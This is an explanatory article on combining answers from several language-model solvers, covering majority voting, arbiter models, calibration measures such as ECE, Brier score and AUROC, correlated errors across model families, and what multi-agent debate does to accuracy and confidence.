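# Arbitration among several solvers: when it improves calibration and what disagreement says about uncertainty

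## What arbitration and calibration mean

Several AI models, or several runs of one model, can answer the same question, and a rule or a further model can then turn their answers into a single answer with a confidence attached. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text and can reply differently each time they run. Each model or run that answers the question is a *solver*, and the solvers whose answers count together form a *panel*. *Arbitration* is any procedure that leads from the panel's answers to a final one. People use it in the hope of getting more right answers, and because agreement within the panel looks like evidence of how far to trust the result, although a procedure that gives right answers can still be a bad guide to how far to trust them.

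The idea is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem: if jurors judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed that a weighted average of two forecasts can have a smaller error than either, and forecast combination then became its own subject. Machine-learning researchers later built ensembles of neural networks. According to *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), these ensembles give more trustworthy probabilities than single networks but usually require numeric outputs of a fixed size, so they do not carry over directly to free text. For language models, the simplest version is self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning from one model and takes the most common final answer.

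### One question, five answers

Suppose five solvers get the question "In what year did this railway bridge open?" Three answer 1874, one answers 1871 and one answers 1881. The *vote share*, the fraction of solvers who gave the most common answer, is 0.6.

The simplest way to arbitrate is to count the answers, which gives 1874. Counting always *chooses* an answer that some solver gave, while *combining* can produce a new one. Averaging the five years gives 1874.8, which no solver proposed and which makes no sense as a date, but averaging works well when the solvers have stated probabilities. The result then depends on the formula. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) explains that a simple average gives a compromise between the inputs, while rules that multiply probabilities raise confidence when several sources support the same answer. Combining text answers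 means writing a new one. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, separates methods that select one finished response from methods that select a few and feed them to a model that writes a new one. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model organises three candidate answers into notes, and a separate call writes the final answer from the notes without seeing the originals.

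Arbitration also varies in whether a fixed rule or an *arbiter* decides. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same votes, and anyone can check it by hand. An arbiter is a model that reads the solvers' answers and chooses or writes the final one. It can take the solvers' reasons into account. If the only solver that answered 1881 explains that 1874 was the year construction began, the arbiter may side with that solver against the majority. An arbiter can also ignore the solvers' answers and solve the problem again itself, which looks the same from outside as good arbitration.

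*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) compares an arbiter with plain voting and with a fresh attempt by the same model. The arbiter, a small language model called Qwen3-4B, read four candidate solutions to a competition mathematics problem and wrote its own answer. When all four candidates were wrong, any method that only chose among them had to score zero. The arbiter got 15.5% of those problems right, but the same model got 27.7% right without seeing any candidates, so the arbiter's score doesn't show that the candidates helped. When at least two candidates were right, plain voting scored 96.0% and the arbiter 88.7%, a gap that the statistical test could not distinguish from chance. The study used one 4-billion-parameter model on sixty problems, so the percentages probably won't generalize, but the design should. An arbiter has to beat both a vote count and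 a fresh attempt before the panel gets any credit for its answer.

### Calibration

The panel chose 1874 with a vote share of 0.6, but counting votes does not by itself make 0.6 the probability that 1874 is right.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

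$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a solver is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives at confidence 0.8 are right. A single answer, such as "the bridge opened in 1874" at 60% confidence, is either right or wrong, so checking the 60% requires many answers given at that confidence.

Measuring calibration also requires deciding what counts as the confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three candidates for a single model: the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The same model can be well calibrated on one of these but not on another. With a panel of models, agreement among them is a fourth candidate.

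Suppose a panel answers ten bridge questions and we use the vote share as the confidence. The panel is unanimous on five questions and splits 3–1–1 on the other five.

| Vote | Questions | Confidence | Right answers | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3–1–1 | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |

The most common summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

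$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For the ten answers, this gives $0.5 \times |0.8 - 1.0| + 0.5 \times |0.4 - 0.6| = 0.2$. The panel is overconfident by 20 percentage points at both confidence levels.

ECE depends on where the bins fall, so it is hard to interpret without the binning scheme. Suppose the split votes had been right four times out of five. Unanimous answers would then be overconfident by 0.2 and split answers underconfident by 0.2, and with two bins the ECE would still be 0.2. With all ten answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.8, and the ECE would be zero.

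### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The name comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a quarrel about how to grade weather forecasts that had already run for more than half a century. (Some authors, such as those behind *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), call the formula above the Half-Brier score. Adding up the squared error for both outcomes, right and wrong, doubles it, so published scores are not always comparable.)

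In the ten-answer set, the four right answers at confidence 1.0 each have a squared error of 0, and the wrong one has a squared error of 1. At confidence 0.6, the two right answers each have a squared error of 0.16, and the three wrong ones each have 0.36. The squared errors add up to 2.4, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.24.

To see what that number contains, take all the answers at one confidence $p$ and let $q$ be the share of them that are right. Their average cost, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it, is

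$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$. The only way to lower the cost by changing the stated confidence is to move $p$ towards $q$, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*: honest probabilities earn the best expected score. Now average over all confidence levels, with $w_k$ for the share of answers at level $k$ and $\bar{y}$ for overall accuracy. The leftover terms $q_k(1-q_k)$ average to $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the spread of the $q_k$ around $\bar{y}$, so

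$$\text{Brier} = R - S + U.$$

Here the reliability $R$ is the weighted average of the squared gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. The resolution $S$ is the spread just mentioned, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, and $U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ is the base-rate uncertainty.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to Murphy (1973). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it to other proper scores and to questions with more than two outcomes. *Reliability* is a misleading name for the squared calibration error, because a larger value is worse. *Resolution* is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a larger value is better. *Base-rate uncertainty* depends only on how often the answers are right.

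For the ten answers, reliability is 0.04, resolution is 0.04 and base-rate uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The panel's agreement carried information, since unanimous answers were right twice as often as split ones, but overconfidence raised the score by exactly as much as that information lowered it. A system that stated 0.6 for every answer would also have scored 0.24. Relabelling the two confidence levels 0.8 and 0.4 would eliminate the reliability term and lower the score to 0.20. *Recalibration* aims to do this by fitting a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers.

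### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scale confidence is measured on. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

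The ten-answer set has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 12 pairs, the right answer is unanimous and the wrong one is split, so the right answer has higher confidence. Ten pairs are ties, which count half, and in the other two the wrong answer has higher confidence. AUROC is therefore $(12 + 5)/24$, about 0.71. Relabelling the confidence levels as 0.8 and 0.4 does not change AUROC, because their order stays the same.

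All those ties occur because the vote share can take only five values with five solvers. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason for judging agreement scores by their ranking.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination come apart

A system that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. It also has an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Because ECE is this easy to game, a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a panel's confidence scores are useful.

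Even in less extreme cases, a well-calibrated model with weak discrimination has to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers means losing 52% of the correct ones. The loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only around 0.95. In the published results they collected for factual questions, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. That range may be out of date, since some of the results come from models as old as GPT-4, but the arithmetic of the trade-off holds for any model.

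A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. In the standard historical example, from image recognition, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one but much more overconfident. Among recent language models, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 came second in accuracy but had an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3 but only 41% accurate. Accuracy and calibration tended to rise together across the models in that test, but not dependably enough to infer one from the other.

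ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, claim the same separation on weaker grounds. They asked fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions and report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score of 0.103 ties with that of the supposed winner, Claude Opus 4.6, and the Brier score mixes calibration with the other two parts anyway. Their human volunteer is more interesting. He or she got 70.5% right, against 82.7% for Gemini, and scored 0.105, practically the same. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.208 at the volunteer's accuracy and 0.143 at Gemini's. The volunteer's confidence judgements therefore took 0.103 off the score that a constant base rate would have earned, and Gemini's took off 0.040. One person with a minute per question and internet access is a thin baseline. Still, two nearly equal Brier scores can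 hide very different mixtures of knowing the answer and knowing when one knows it.

More reasoning doesn't reliably fix a model's confidence either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes small models whose confidence rose faster than their correctness when they had more room to reason on problems designed to mislead them. The paper doesn't present this as a general law. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a better (lower) Brier score at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141), though a Brier score can also improve just because more answers are right.

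Anyone assembling a panel will have to measure all this directly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration figures.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty lies in the question or the outcome, and better knowledge would not remove it. The next toss of a fair coin is the plain example. A solver that understands coins perfectly should say 0.5 for heads, and on a long run of tosses it should say 0.5 every time. Constant confidence, useless in the cases above, is the best anyone can do here. (The base-rate term in the Brier score shares the word "uncertainty" and is something else: it reflects how often the answers are right and is indifferent to the reason.)

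*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the solver does not know, and better knowledge would remove it. If the bridge's opening date never appeared in a model's training data, the model can only guess, but the date is recorded in an archive and a search would find it.

Some cases are harder to classify. The word "open" might mean the first goods train or the mayor's ceremony three years earlier. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class such ambiguity as aleatoric, yet one question to the person asking would resolve it. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, makes a related objection to the two-way split, which it says has served well in structured tasks such as classification but is a poor fit for conversational systems.

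The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. An archive search can help find the missing date, but it doesn't clarify the question. ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and the vote do not separate the two kinds. Five solvers can split 3–1–1 because they never learned the date, or because they read "open" differently even though they know the bridge's history well.

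## Choosing solvers whose errors differ

A vote can correct a solver's mistake only when enough of the other solvers avoid it. If all five solvers learned the same wrong opening year for a bridge, the vote will select that year. A good panel therefore needs solvers that are often right and seldom wrong together, though these two aims conflict more than one might expect.

### What independent votes would give

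Condorcet's jury theorem describes the ideal case. Take questions with two options and five solvers, each right 70% of the time, whose errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five solvers are right:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five solvers are right.) If five solvers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. With fifteen such solvers, the majority would be right 95.0% of the time.

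When each solver is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding solvers makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time and a majority of fifteen 21.3%, falling towards zero as the panel grows. With more than two options, solvers can be right less than half the time and still win the vote, provided their wrong answers are spread across the other options. If each solver has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and a 20% chance of choosing each of three wrong ones, a large panel settles on the right one. If one wrong option has a 45% chance instead, the panel settles on that.

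Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on three fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, so its average accuracy is 70%. The majority answer from five runs is right on 99.1% of the easier questions and 31.7% of the harder ones, or 72.2% overall. If the model had a 70% chance on every question, the majority would be right 83.7% of the time. With an unlimited number of runs, the majority gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong, so its accuracy is 60%, lower than the 70% from a single run.

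### The effective number of votes

The runs in that example are independent on any one question, but across the whole set their errors cluster on the harder ones. *Error correlation* measures this clustering. Write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two solvers' records. If each record has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ records has variance

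$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

Independent solvers would give $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated panel is therefore only as steady as a smaller independent panel of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Error correlation | 3 solvers | 5 solvers | 9 solvers | No limit on solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
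| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five solvers count as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of solvers counts as more than 2. The formula describes how steady the vote share is, but the majority's accuracy also depends on how the errors cluster. In the model with easier and harder questions, the correlation is 0.29, so five runs count as 2.3 independent votes, yet adding enough runs would make the majority less accurate.

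Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The first five already supplied 1.96. Kohli also simulated how the same models would vote if their errors were independent, allowing for how much people disagreed on each item. The simulated vote was right about 94% of the time, while the real one was right 72.0% of the time. Human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard, so part of the 22-point gap may still come from difficult items.

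### How often models make the same mistake

The correlation above measures how strongly two solvers tend to be wrong on the same questions. On multiple-choice questions, it also matters whether they choose the same wrong option, because wrong votes split among several options rarely outnumber the votes for the right one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a large scale. They used three datasets:

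- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models;
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard;
- ratings by 20 models of how well a résumé fits a job description, for 1,800 pairs of résumé and job.

For the two leaderboards, they counted how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This stops two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. On HELM, pairs matched 60% of the time, where random picks among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. The résumé ratings have no wrong options to match, so for those they correlated the models' deviations from human ratings. For two models of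 average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

More accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies had a matching rate of about 60%. Sharing a company added 2 percentage points, and making both models one standard deviation more accurate added about 13. On Hugging Face, a shared company (7 points) or a shared architecture (8 points) added somewhat more than the same increase in accuracy (5 points).

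Better models can share some of their errors without having learned from the same material. They rule out the implausible options, and if only one plausible wrong option remains, those that err will pick it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Whatever the cause, if most of a panel of strong models choose the same wrong option, the majority vote will be wrong.

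Newer models also tend to make the same errors on questions about Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, without internet access. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The team doesn't explain how it calculated this average, so the figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 60% on HELM. A majority vote of all fifteen models scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

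Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true if one already knows which model is best. But the fifteen models average 0.746 and only four of them beat the vote, so voting is much better than picking a model at random. The panel also included models that scored as low as 0.577, and the team did not test a smaller panel of strong models or weighted voting.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen solvers guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for their conclusion that the panel collectively knew the answers.

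### Three sources of variety

The easiest way to fill a panel is to *resample* one model. Each run can take a different line of reasoning, so the vote can outweigh an arithmetic slip or a careless reading in a minority of runs. Every run has the chosen model's accuracy, so the panel has no weaker members. But resampling can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it can't outvote a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

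*Changing the prompt or the role* varies how the solver approaches the question. One prompt can ask when the first train crossed the bridge and another when the mayor opened it. Telling a model to answer as a historian or as an engineer doesn't change its training. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) compared voting over reworded versions of a question with one model to voting over different models, using three sets of yes/no questions. Voting over reworded questions was consistently more accurate. In the paper's analysis of GPT and LLaMA models, the accuracy of the vote over different models typically fell between that of the best and the worst model.

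Kohli found that changing the prompts helped less. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or making the output more random left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli applied each change to all nine models at once, so did not test a panel whose members have different prompts.

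Of these methods, only using *different model families* varies the training itself, so only it can bring in a missing fact. The company name is a poor guide to how much the training varies. In Kohli's panel, error correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The best models also tended to fail on the same items. Keeping only the best model from each family cut the effective number of votes to 1.93, below the 2.1 expected from reducing the panel from nine models to seven.

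### What a weaker solver costs

Mixing families usually means accepting solvers that are worse than the best one. Suppose the best solver is right 90% of the time on two-option questions and two others are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least two of the three are right is

$$2(0.9)(0.7) + (0.7)^2 - 2(0.9)(0.7)^2 = 0.868.$$

The two helpers have lowered accuracy, because they can outvote the best solver when it is right. They break even at 75% accuracy and help only above that. Correlated errors usually raise this threshold, because the helpers then correct fewer of the best solver's mistakes.

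Individual accuracy isn't enough to decide which solver to remove, though. Kohli removed each of the nine models in turn, and the panel became more accurate in six cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while removing Llama 4 Scout lowered it, even though Scout's error rate was slightly higher (33.2% against 32.4%). Gemini's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so its vote mostly repeated theirs.

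Weak candidate answers can make an arbiter less accurate even when it is free to ignore them. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) tested one arbiter on 200 factual questions. Without any candidate answers, it was right 46.5% of the time. Answers from three small models lowered this to 41.5%, and answers from three stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, raised it to 62.0%. The stronger models also had more room to reason, so the choice of models may not explain all of the difference.

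It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from having different candidates. The arbiter scored 55.3% when it saw one of the stronger answers and two empty slots, and 58.7% when it saw that same answer three times. The gain from variety is therefore 6.7 points by the first comparison and 3.3 by the second, so a claim about how much diversity improved a panel means little unless it specifies the baseline.

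### Mixed panels against resampling the best model

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, make the strongest case for resampling one model. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models propose responses and another model merges them into one. The team compared merging six proposals from six different models with merging six from the best of those models, using the same merging model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following by having a model compare each response with a reference response, the merged responses won 59.1% of comparisons when the proposals came from six models and 65.7% when they all came from the best one.

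That was a hard test for mixing, because the best model alone won 53.1% and the weakest only 25.4%. The team then tried three specialists, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, resampling the right specialist beat all thirteen mixtures, though by only 0.1 points on general knowledge. Doing this requires knowing which specialist to use. On a combined task built to favour mixing, two mixtures did better than resampling, by 0.17% and 0.35%. Across more than 200 experiments, higher quality and greater diversity of proposals were both associated with better results, but quality had the stronger association.

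*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a method called ModelSwitch. The method splits a fixed number of runs equally between models, starts with the strongest, and stops early if that model gives the same answer every time. On MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72.7% with one run and GPT-4o mini scored 71.7%. With up to sixteen runs, resampling Gemini reached 75.3%, and switching between the two models reached 79.7%. Switching also beat resampling on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, where the two models' scores were more than ten points apart.

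The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models, since ModelSwitch also gives more weight to models that answer consistently or have done well before, while the resampled runs were combined by a plain vote. The headline gain on MMLU-Pro, from 53% to 63.2%, is larger only because it compares fifteen runs of three models with a single run of the best one.

Mixing models can correct an error that resampling one model can't, because different models may err in different ways. Suppose two models both give the right answer, A, in 40% of their runs. The first gives B in 50% and C in 10%, and the second gives C in 50% and B in 10%. Over many runs, the most common answer from either model alone is wrong. If we pool equal numbers of runs from both, A wins with 40% of the votes, while B and C get 30% each. If both models had given B in 50% of their runs, B would have won the pooled vote with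 50%.

This helps reconcile the two sets of results. ModelSwitch used two models of nearly equal accuracy on MathBench, while the Mixture-of-Agents test used six whose accuracy varied widely. Both used models from 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Since more accurate models share more errors, mixing today's best models might help less, but neither experiment tests that. There is little newer evidence. In smaller comparisons with weaker candidates, Kim found no clear benefit over using the arbiter alone, whether the candidates came from one model or several. On one dataset, three samples from one model lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and answers from two models lowered it by 3.0, but the second figure has a margin of about six points either way.

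For now, resampling the best model is a sensible default unless a mixed panel beats it. However, all these comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. A mixed panel that only matches the best model's accuracy could still be useful if its disagreement reveals errors that the best model repeats in every run.

### Choosing a panel from a labelled sample

Choosing the panel with the highest diversity score is unreliable, because a high score can reflect low accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) audited all 31,900 possible panels of two to four models from a pool of thirty, using 356 MMLU-Pro questions. One diversity score, the share of questions that two models do not both get right, had a rank correlation of 0.991 with low average accuracy, so choosing panels by that score would mostly mean choosing inaccurate models.

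For two models, the reason is partly arithmetic:

$$\text{average error rate} = \text{share both get wrong} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{share only one gets wrong}.$$

At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement must mean fewer shared errors, which is good. But disagreement can also rise because accuracy has fallen. After the audit adjusted for accuracy, the share of questions that both models get wrong was the most dependable signal, with a larger share going with a smaller gain from voting. It predicted only slightly better than chance, though, which panels of three would beat their best member.

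A vote of three beat its best member in only 9.98% of panels, although in every panel the questions that at least one member got right outnumbered those the best member got right. This figure covers all possible panels, including many that nobody would choose. The comparison also favours the single model, because the audit picked the best member on the same questions it used for scoring. When it picked the best member on half the questions and scored on the other half, the rate rose to 18.71%.

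A workable procedure follows from these results.

1. **Collect answers.** Take a few hundred questions with known answers, of the kind the panel will face, and set half aside. Run every candidate several times with its intended prompt. Keep the solvers from seeing each other's answers, since discussion creates correlation of its own. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes settled after about 200 items.

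2. **Measure accuracy.** On the first half, find the best solver and drop candidates that are clearly too weak to help it. Small differences mean little. With 305 questions, Manrique and colleagues could not separate Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, whose scores ran from 0.856 to 0.869.

3. **Measure pairwise error correlation.** For each pair, count the questions that both get right ($a$), only the first gets right ($b$), only the second gets right ($c$) and both get wrong ($d$). The correlation is
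$$r = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$
Suppose solver X is wrong on 40 of 200 questions. Solver Y is also wrong on 40, and 24 of these are the same questions, so $r$ is 0.5. Solver Z is wrong on 50 but shares only 16 errors with X, so $r$ is 0.17. Z is less accurate than Y but may well be the better partner. For questions with several options, also count how often a pair chooses the same wrong one.

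4. **Count how often at least one solver is right.** This is the ceiling for any rule that chooses among the panel's answers. X alone is right on 80% of the questions, at least one of X and Y on 88%, and at least one of X and Z on 92%. Compare these with what guessing would add. On four-option questions, a partner that guessed at random would already lift X to about 85%, so Y adds little.

5. **Test the actual vote.** Use the first three measures to shortlist a few panels of three to five solvers, and fix the voting rule. On the half set aside, compare each panel with a single run of the best solver and with as many runs of that solver as the panel has members. If no mixed panel beats the resampled solver, use the resampled solver. Repeat the test when a provider replaces one of the models, because the new version may share different errors with the rest.

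## Deciding whether solvers may see each other's answers

A panel chosen because its members err differently can lose that variety once they read each other's answers. The usual way to let them do so is *multi-agent debate*, which has four steps:

1. Each solver answers the question on its own.
2. Each solver receives the question again, together with its own response and those of the others.
3. Each solver writes a revised answer, using the others' responses as advice. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for several rounds.
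4. A majority vote over the last answers decides.

Suppose three of five solvers first answer that a railway bridge opened in 1874, and the other two each give a different year. After two rounds of seeing each other's answers, all five answer 1874. The vote share for 1874 has risen from 0.6 to 1.0, but whether 1874 is any more likely to be correct depends on why the two dissenters changed their answers.

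### What a changed vote is worth

If five solvers are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions and their errors are independent, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides those odds by 1.5.

| First vote | Share of questions | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 8.8% | 88% |
| 4–1 | 33.6% | 77% |
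| 3–2 | 57.6% | 60% |

Over all questions, the majority is right 68.3% of the time.

If the solvers then talk until they agree, without any of them learning anything new, every question ends 5–0 and the vote share is always 1.0. If they settle on the answer of one solver picked at random, the panel is right 60% of the time, so the ECE is 0.4 and the Brier score is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.6. If they settle on the first majority's answer, accuracy is 68.3%, still 32 points below the vote share. (The section on turning votes into probabilities covers measurements of this overconfidence.) In both cases the vote share has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for every question. It no longer separates questions with an 88% chance of a right answer from questions with a 60% chance, as the first votes did.

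A changed vote can still carry some evidence, depending on how much more readily the solver adopts a right answer than a wrong one. If a dissenter adopts a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, its change of mind multiplies the odds by 1.5, which only cancels its original vote against the answer. So if a 3–2 split becomes 5–0 in this way, the answer has a 77% chance of being right, compared with 88% if the solvers had agreed from the start. If the dissenter adopts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time, the factor is 1.125. If it adopts anything it reads, the factor is 1 and the chance stays at 60%, even though the final tally is still 5–0.

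### The martingale argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate by itself should leave a solver's expected correctness unchanged. In their model, each solver keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After reading a round of answers, it adds one to the matching count for each answer it saw, including its own.

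Suppose five identical solvers each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If $k$ of the five answer correctly in the first round, each solver's belief in the right answer becomes $(3+k)/10$. Chance can raise this belief to 0.8, if all five are right, or lower it to 0.4, if only one is. On average three are right, so the average belief stays at 0.6.

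The general case works the same way. Let $p_{t-1}$ be the solver's belief in the right answer, $S$ its total number of counts and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If those answers are right with average probability $p_{t-1}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{past}] = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{S+n} = p_{t-1}.$$

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Belief can drift a long way on a particular question, but on average it neither rises nor falls, however many rounds the solvers talk.

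The theorem applies to the average solver, but the majority vote can become less accurate after an exchange. In the example with five solvers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 66.7% after one exchange. A drift in belief from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the majority's accuracy by 26 points, but a drift from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers it by 37. Unanimous votes also become more common, rising from 8.8% to 12.3%, so the panel looks more certain even though it is slightly less accurate.

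The result depends on the answers a solver reads being, on average, exactly as good as its own belief. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds when identical solvers all see each other's answers. It can fail when solvers are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours' answers. When the solvers differ, an individual's belief may rise or fall. The group's belief is still a martingale if every solver sees all the others' answers and all have the same total count.

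A more serious limitation is that the model does not account for the reasoning behind an answer, so a careful proof and a bare guess each add one count. The theorem therefore describes what happens when solvers treat answers as votes, but it does not establish whether real models do.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested this with five runs of one model on seven question sets covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and choosing between two replies. The table shows average accuracy for debates in which every solver saw all the answers.

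| Model | One run | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

On average, voting without any exchange did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But Qwen's advantage from voting comes entirely from the two mathematical sets. On the hundred arithmetic questions, the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other five sets, the debate was ahead by about 1.3 points on average for Qwen, while the vote was ahead by 1.4 for Llama.

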